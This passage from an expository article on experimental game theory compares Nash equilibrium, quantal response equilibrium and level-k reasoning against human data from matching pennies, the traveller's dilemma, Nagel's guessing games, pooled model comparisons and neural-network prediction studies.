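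| Row's prize at Top-Left | Top in equilibrium | Top observed | Left in equilibrium | Left observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Equilibrium predicts the row player's choices well only when the game is symmetric, and Goeree and Holt attribute that success to coincidence. The column player's choices stayed fairly close to equilibrium whether or not the game was symmetric.

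Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of Row's response. But if everyone has the same precision, the logit formula predicts that at most about 85% of Rows choose Top when the prize is 320. In the experiment, 24 of the 25 Rows chose Top. If the true rate were 85%, at least 24 would do so about 9% of the time, so the sample is too small to tell whether the 85% limit is wrong.

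Level-k reasoning also predicts the correct direction. A level-1 Row expects Column to choose at random. When the prize is 320, Row's expected payoff is 180 from Top and 60 from Bottom, so Row chooses Top. When the prize is 44, the expected payoffs are 42 and 60, so Row chooses Bottom. A level-2 Column anticipates Row's choice and avoids the match.

The traveller's dilemma, where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, gives a cleaner comparison. Goeree and Holt ran it with claims from 180 to 300 cents and varied the reward the higher claimant pays the lower one. In equilibrium both claim 180, whatever the reward. When the reward was 180 cents, nearly 80% of subjects claimed 180 and the average claim was 201. When the reward was 5 cents, about as many chose the top of the range, and the average was 280.

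A level-1 player would behave in much the same way. Against a random claim, raising one's own claim from x to x + 1 changes the expected payoff by

(300 − x − 2 × reward)/121.

With a reward of 5, this stays positive until x reaches 290. With a reward of 180, it is always negative, so the player claims 180.

Another of Goeree and Holt's games had a column that no equilibrium uses. It paid the column player 30 cents for certain, while each of the other three columns could lose that player a dollar or more. About two thirds of column players chose the safe column. When Goeree and Holt added $3 to every payoff so that nobody could lose money, 64% still chose it.

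The safe column was the best response to what the Rows were doing. In the first version 68% of Rows chose Top and the rest chose Bottom, so Column's other options would have averaged −1 cent or worse. Top was a good choice for the Rows too, because about a quarter of the Columns chose Left, which paid a Row at Top 200 cents. If every Row had chosen Top, Column would have preferred Left to the safe column, and if every Column had played safe, Row would have preferred Bottom. So a minority on each side kept the other side's majority choice worthwhile. Only an equilibrium with noise, such as quantal response equilibrium, can describe this kind of balance.

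### Guesses that move and reasoning that doesn't

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose numbers from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average. If the multiple is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

Nagel proposed that people start from 50, the average of random choices, and multiply by the fraction once for each step of reasoning. The table compares these steps with the first-round guesses. The last column is the average guess times the fraction.

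| Fraction | One step | Two steps | Average guess | Winning target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| 4/3 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.1 | 80.2 |

With the two lower fractions, nobody chose 0 in the first round and only 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half the guesses were close to the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning give, and few players went further. Two steps also gave a guess close to the winning target.

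Some fractions make it easier to tell players' reasoning procedures apart. Instead of starting from 50, a player could reason that no average can exceed 100, so no winning target can exceed 100 times the fraction, and repeat the argument from there. With a fraction of 1/2, this gives 50, 25 and 12.5, the same numbers as starting from 50, but each is reached one step later. With 2/3, it gives 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, whereas starting from 50 gives 33.3 and 22.2. Nagel's data from the two fractions other than 1/2 did not fit a starting point of 100.

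Each group played four rounds and learned the results after each one. In the sessions with 1/2, more than half the guesses were below 1 by the last round, although only three of 48 people chose 0. Guesses fell more slowly in the sessions with 2/3, where the average guesses in the last round ranged from 3.2 to 16.7.

Players' guesses fell towards equilibrium because they kept applying the same short calculation to a lower starting point, not because they were learning to reason like game theorists. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps. Nagel thought a simpler rule described these rounds better. Under this rule, players who had guessed too high relative to the last average cut their guesses more sharply next time, and those who had guessed too low cut them less. About 73% of the adjustments went the way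 this rule predicts.

In other settings, experience can lead people to reason more steps ahead. *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games* (Spiliopoulos, 2009) describes an experiment by Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy in which this happened as people played 30 different games.

Experience does not always lead players to equilibrium. Goeree and Holt cite experiments with uneven matching pennies in which Row still played Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds. In a repeated traveller's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200 and an equilibrium of 80, claims in the last rounds averaged 81 when the reward was 80, but 195 when it was 5.

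A player who guesses well below the average in Nagel's game may win the prize. But in the traveler's dilemma with a reward of 5, a player who claims 80 when others claim 195 receives 85 instead of 195, so the payoffs discourage players from moving to equilibrium.

### Testing the models on games they haven't seen

A model with several adjustable parameters can fit one experiment without predicting the next. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) therefore pooled ten published datasets, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, and tested each model only on games not used to fit it. A model scored well if it gave high probability to the choices people made.

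In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose, so a single such choice would refute the theory. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a probability that players choose at random and fitted its size. The best value was well over a half, so equilibrium has less than half of the weight in the prediction. Even when they used whichever equilibrium best fit the test data, the theory did significantly worse than the best model on most of the datasets. Epsilon-equilibrium would not have helped, because it can also rule out actions that people take, and every game has infinitely many epsilon-equilibria.

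Quantal response equilibrium predicted better than the models of limited reasoning on some datasets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which combines the two ideas, predicted best overall. It assumes that some players choose at random, some respond noisily to random play, and some respond noisily to the second group. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a simpler version that predicted better with two fitted parameters instead of five. Its players have the same kind of beliefs about each other as players in the cognitive hierarchy model.

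The fitted numbers are harder to interpret as facts about people. The economists who proposed the cognitive hierarchy model had suggested an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown's pooled estimate was between 0.70 and 0.76, and their estimate for the four games with the most actions was about 0.22. Quantal level-k put 32% of players at level 0, where they choose at random, while earlier estimates had ranged from none to about 40%. Ordinary level-k put 18% there, but the data were consistent with anything from 1% to 42%, because that model can't distinguish a player who never reasons from one who reasons and then makes a mistake.

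Such estimates can predict badly in another game, as the matching-pennies result shows. When Row's prize is 320, a Column who expects Row to choose at random earns 60 on average from either action, so players at levels 0 and 1 should split evenly. In the pooled estimate, 26% of players are at level 2. If all of them chose Right and the other 74% split evenly, 63% of Columns would choose Right, but 84% did in the experiment. By the same reasoning, about 68% of these Columns must have thought about Row's incentives, perhaps because the large prize made those incentives hard to miss.

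### Harder games, noisier choices

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) has enough data to study how behaviour varies from game to game. It covers 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 generated games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent each time, and learned the results only at the end.

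Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action directly from the game's eight payoffs. The network contains no theory of how people think, so its accuracy gives an estimate of how predictable their choices are. They scored each theory by how much of the gap between random guessing and the network it closed.

| Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
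| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with noise and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Two steps, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Steps and noise that both vary by game | 97% |

A model with one step of reasoning and the same amount of noise in every game achieves most of the attainable predictive accuracy. Most of the remaining improvement came from letting the amount of noise vary by game. Zhu and colleagues used a second neural network to set the noise level from each game's payoffs and kept the rest of the model in its standard form.

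In two games, action A pays 40 if the opponent chooses the first column and 10 if the second. Action B pays 35 and 5 in the first game, and 5 and 35 in the second. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either column, A pays 5 more than B on average in both games, and the two actions are equally risky. A level-1 player with a fixed precision would therefore choose A equally often in both games. But A is easier to recognize as better in the first game, where it pays 5 more whatever the opponent does. In the second, the player has to weigh a gain of 35 in one column against a loss of 25 in the other.

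Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from the features that predicted noisier choices, including this kind of trade-off, the number of reasoning steps needed to reach equilibrium, and how unequal the payoffs are. They tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new players. Choices again responded less to differences in payoff in the more complex games. People also took longer over those games (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure of their choices (0.24). The index explains only about 5% of the variation in response times between games.

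Zhu and colleagues left out every game without a pure equilibrium, including all versions of matching pennies, and the theories disagree most about these games. It is also hard to tell levels of reasoning apart in games with two actions. For instance, if one action is always better, equilibrium players and players at every level from 1 upwards choose it.

The 97% doesn't show that people take a few noisy steps, either. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a model that instead uses a neural network for how people act before they think about the opponent, and a conventional model for their strategic reasoning. It matched the accuracy of GameNet, an earlier network whose workings are hard to interpret. Two models can therefore both predict behaviour well while dividing it very differently between instinct and strategy.

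### Networks that learned from equilibrium play

The same training might even produce both equilibrium players and players who follow a rule of thumb. In *Bounded-Rational Behavior by Neural Networks in Normal Form Games*, Zizzo and Sgroi (2001) trained small neural networks on games with three actions per player, showing them the equilibrium choice each time. On new games, the networks found the equilibrium about 60% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. The figure depends on the scoring standard, and Spiliopoulos reports that it rises to 80% under the loosest one.

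Checking all nine cells would have found the equilibrium every time. Zizzo and Sgroi argue that their networks could not realistically learn a general method from examples and instead learned rules that work in many games, a kind of satisficing that nobody had programmed in.

The two rules that came closest to the networks' choices were picking the action with the highest total payoff, which amounts to level-1 reasoning, and level-2 reasoning. According to Spiliopoulos, level-2 reasoning predicts 85% of the networks' choices. Experiments by Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta had identified the same two rules in people, and Zizzo and Sgroi consider the 60% success rate realistic for people too.

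Spiliopoulos trained networks without showing them any equilibria. They started with no experience and learned by playing random games against each other. Their choices also resembled people's, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.89 across a number of experiments, and they too developed simple rules that fit human play. Learning from perfect players and learning from fellow beginners can lead to similar behaviour, so we can't infer from people's behaviour which way they learned.

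### Telling the procedures apart

Data on how people reach a choice can rule out procedures that the choice alone can't. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta hid the payoffs behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones each subject opened. A level-1 player needs only their own payoffs, whereas a level-2 player must also look at the opponent's. A subject who makes the level-2 choice without opening the opponent's boxes can't have reached it by level-2 reasoning. Opening those boxes is weaker evidence that a subject did use level-2 reasoning, since people may look at a number and ignore it.

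Response times are less informative, because a long pause could mean that the player took an extra step of reasoning or that two options were hard to compare. The students' written explanations in the 11–20 game were more specific, but people may make their reasoning seem more orderly than it was when they explain it afterwards.

Researchers can also ask players what they expect. *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026) asks them how likely an opponent is to use each of ten strategies, including tit for tat. Given each player's stated beliefs, it compares the expected payoff from their chosen strategy with the highest they could have expected. This separates mistaken beliefs from poor responses to them. In the largest group, of 56 people, the typical answer gave each strategy a 10% chance. Level-1 players assume this about opponents, but it is also the easiest answer for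 someone who has no idea.

Researchers can also search for the decision procedure itself instead of fitting the parameters of a given one. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) searches over programs to find readable models of how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors.

The most direct test would have Rows in the matching-pennies game with the prize of 320 play a computer that they know chooses Left 16% of the time, as Columns did. In quantal response equilibrium, players already predict each other correctly, so Rows should choose Top as often as they did against people. Under level-k reasoning, Rows chose Top because they expected Left half the time, which made Top worth 120 cents more than Bottom. Knowing the true figure would reduce that advantage to 11 cents. If Rows are about as noisy as Columns appear to be, level-k reasoning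 implies that they should choose Top over 99% of the time against people but only about 62% of the time against the computer.
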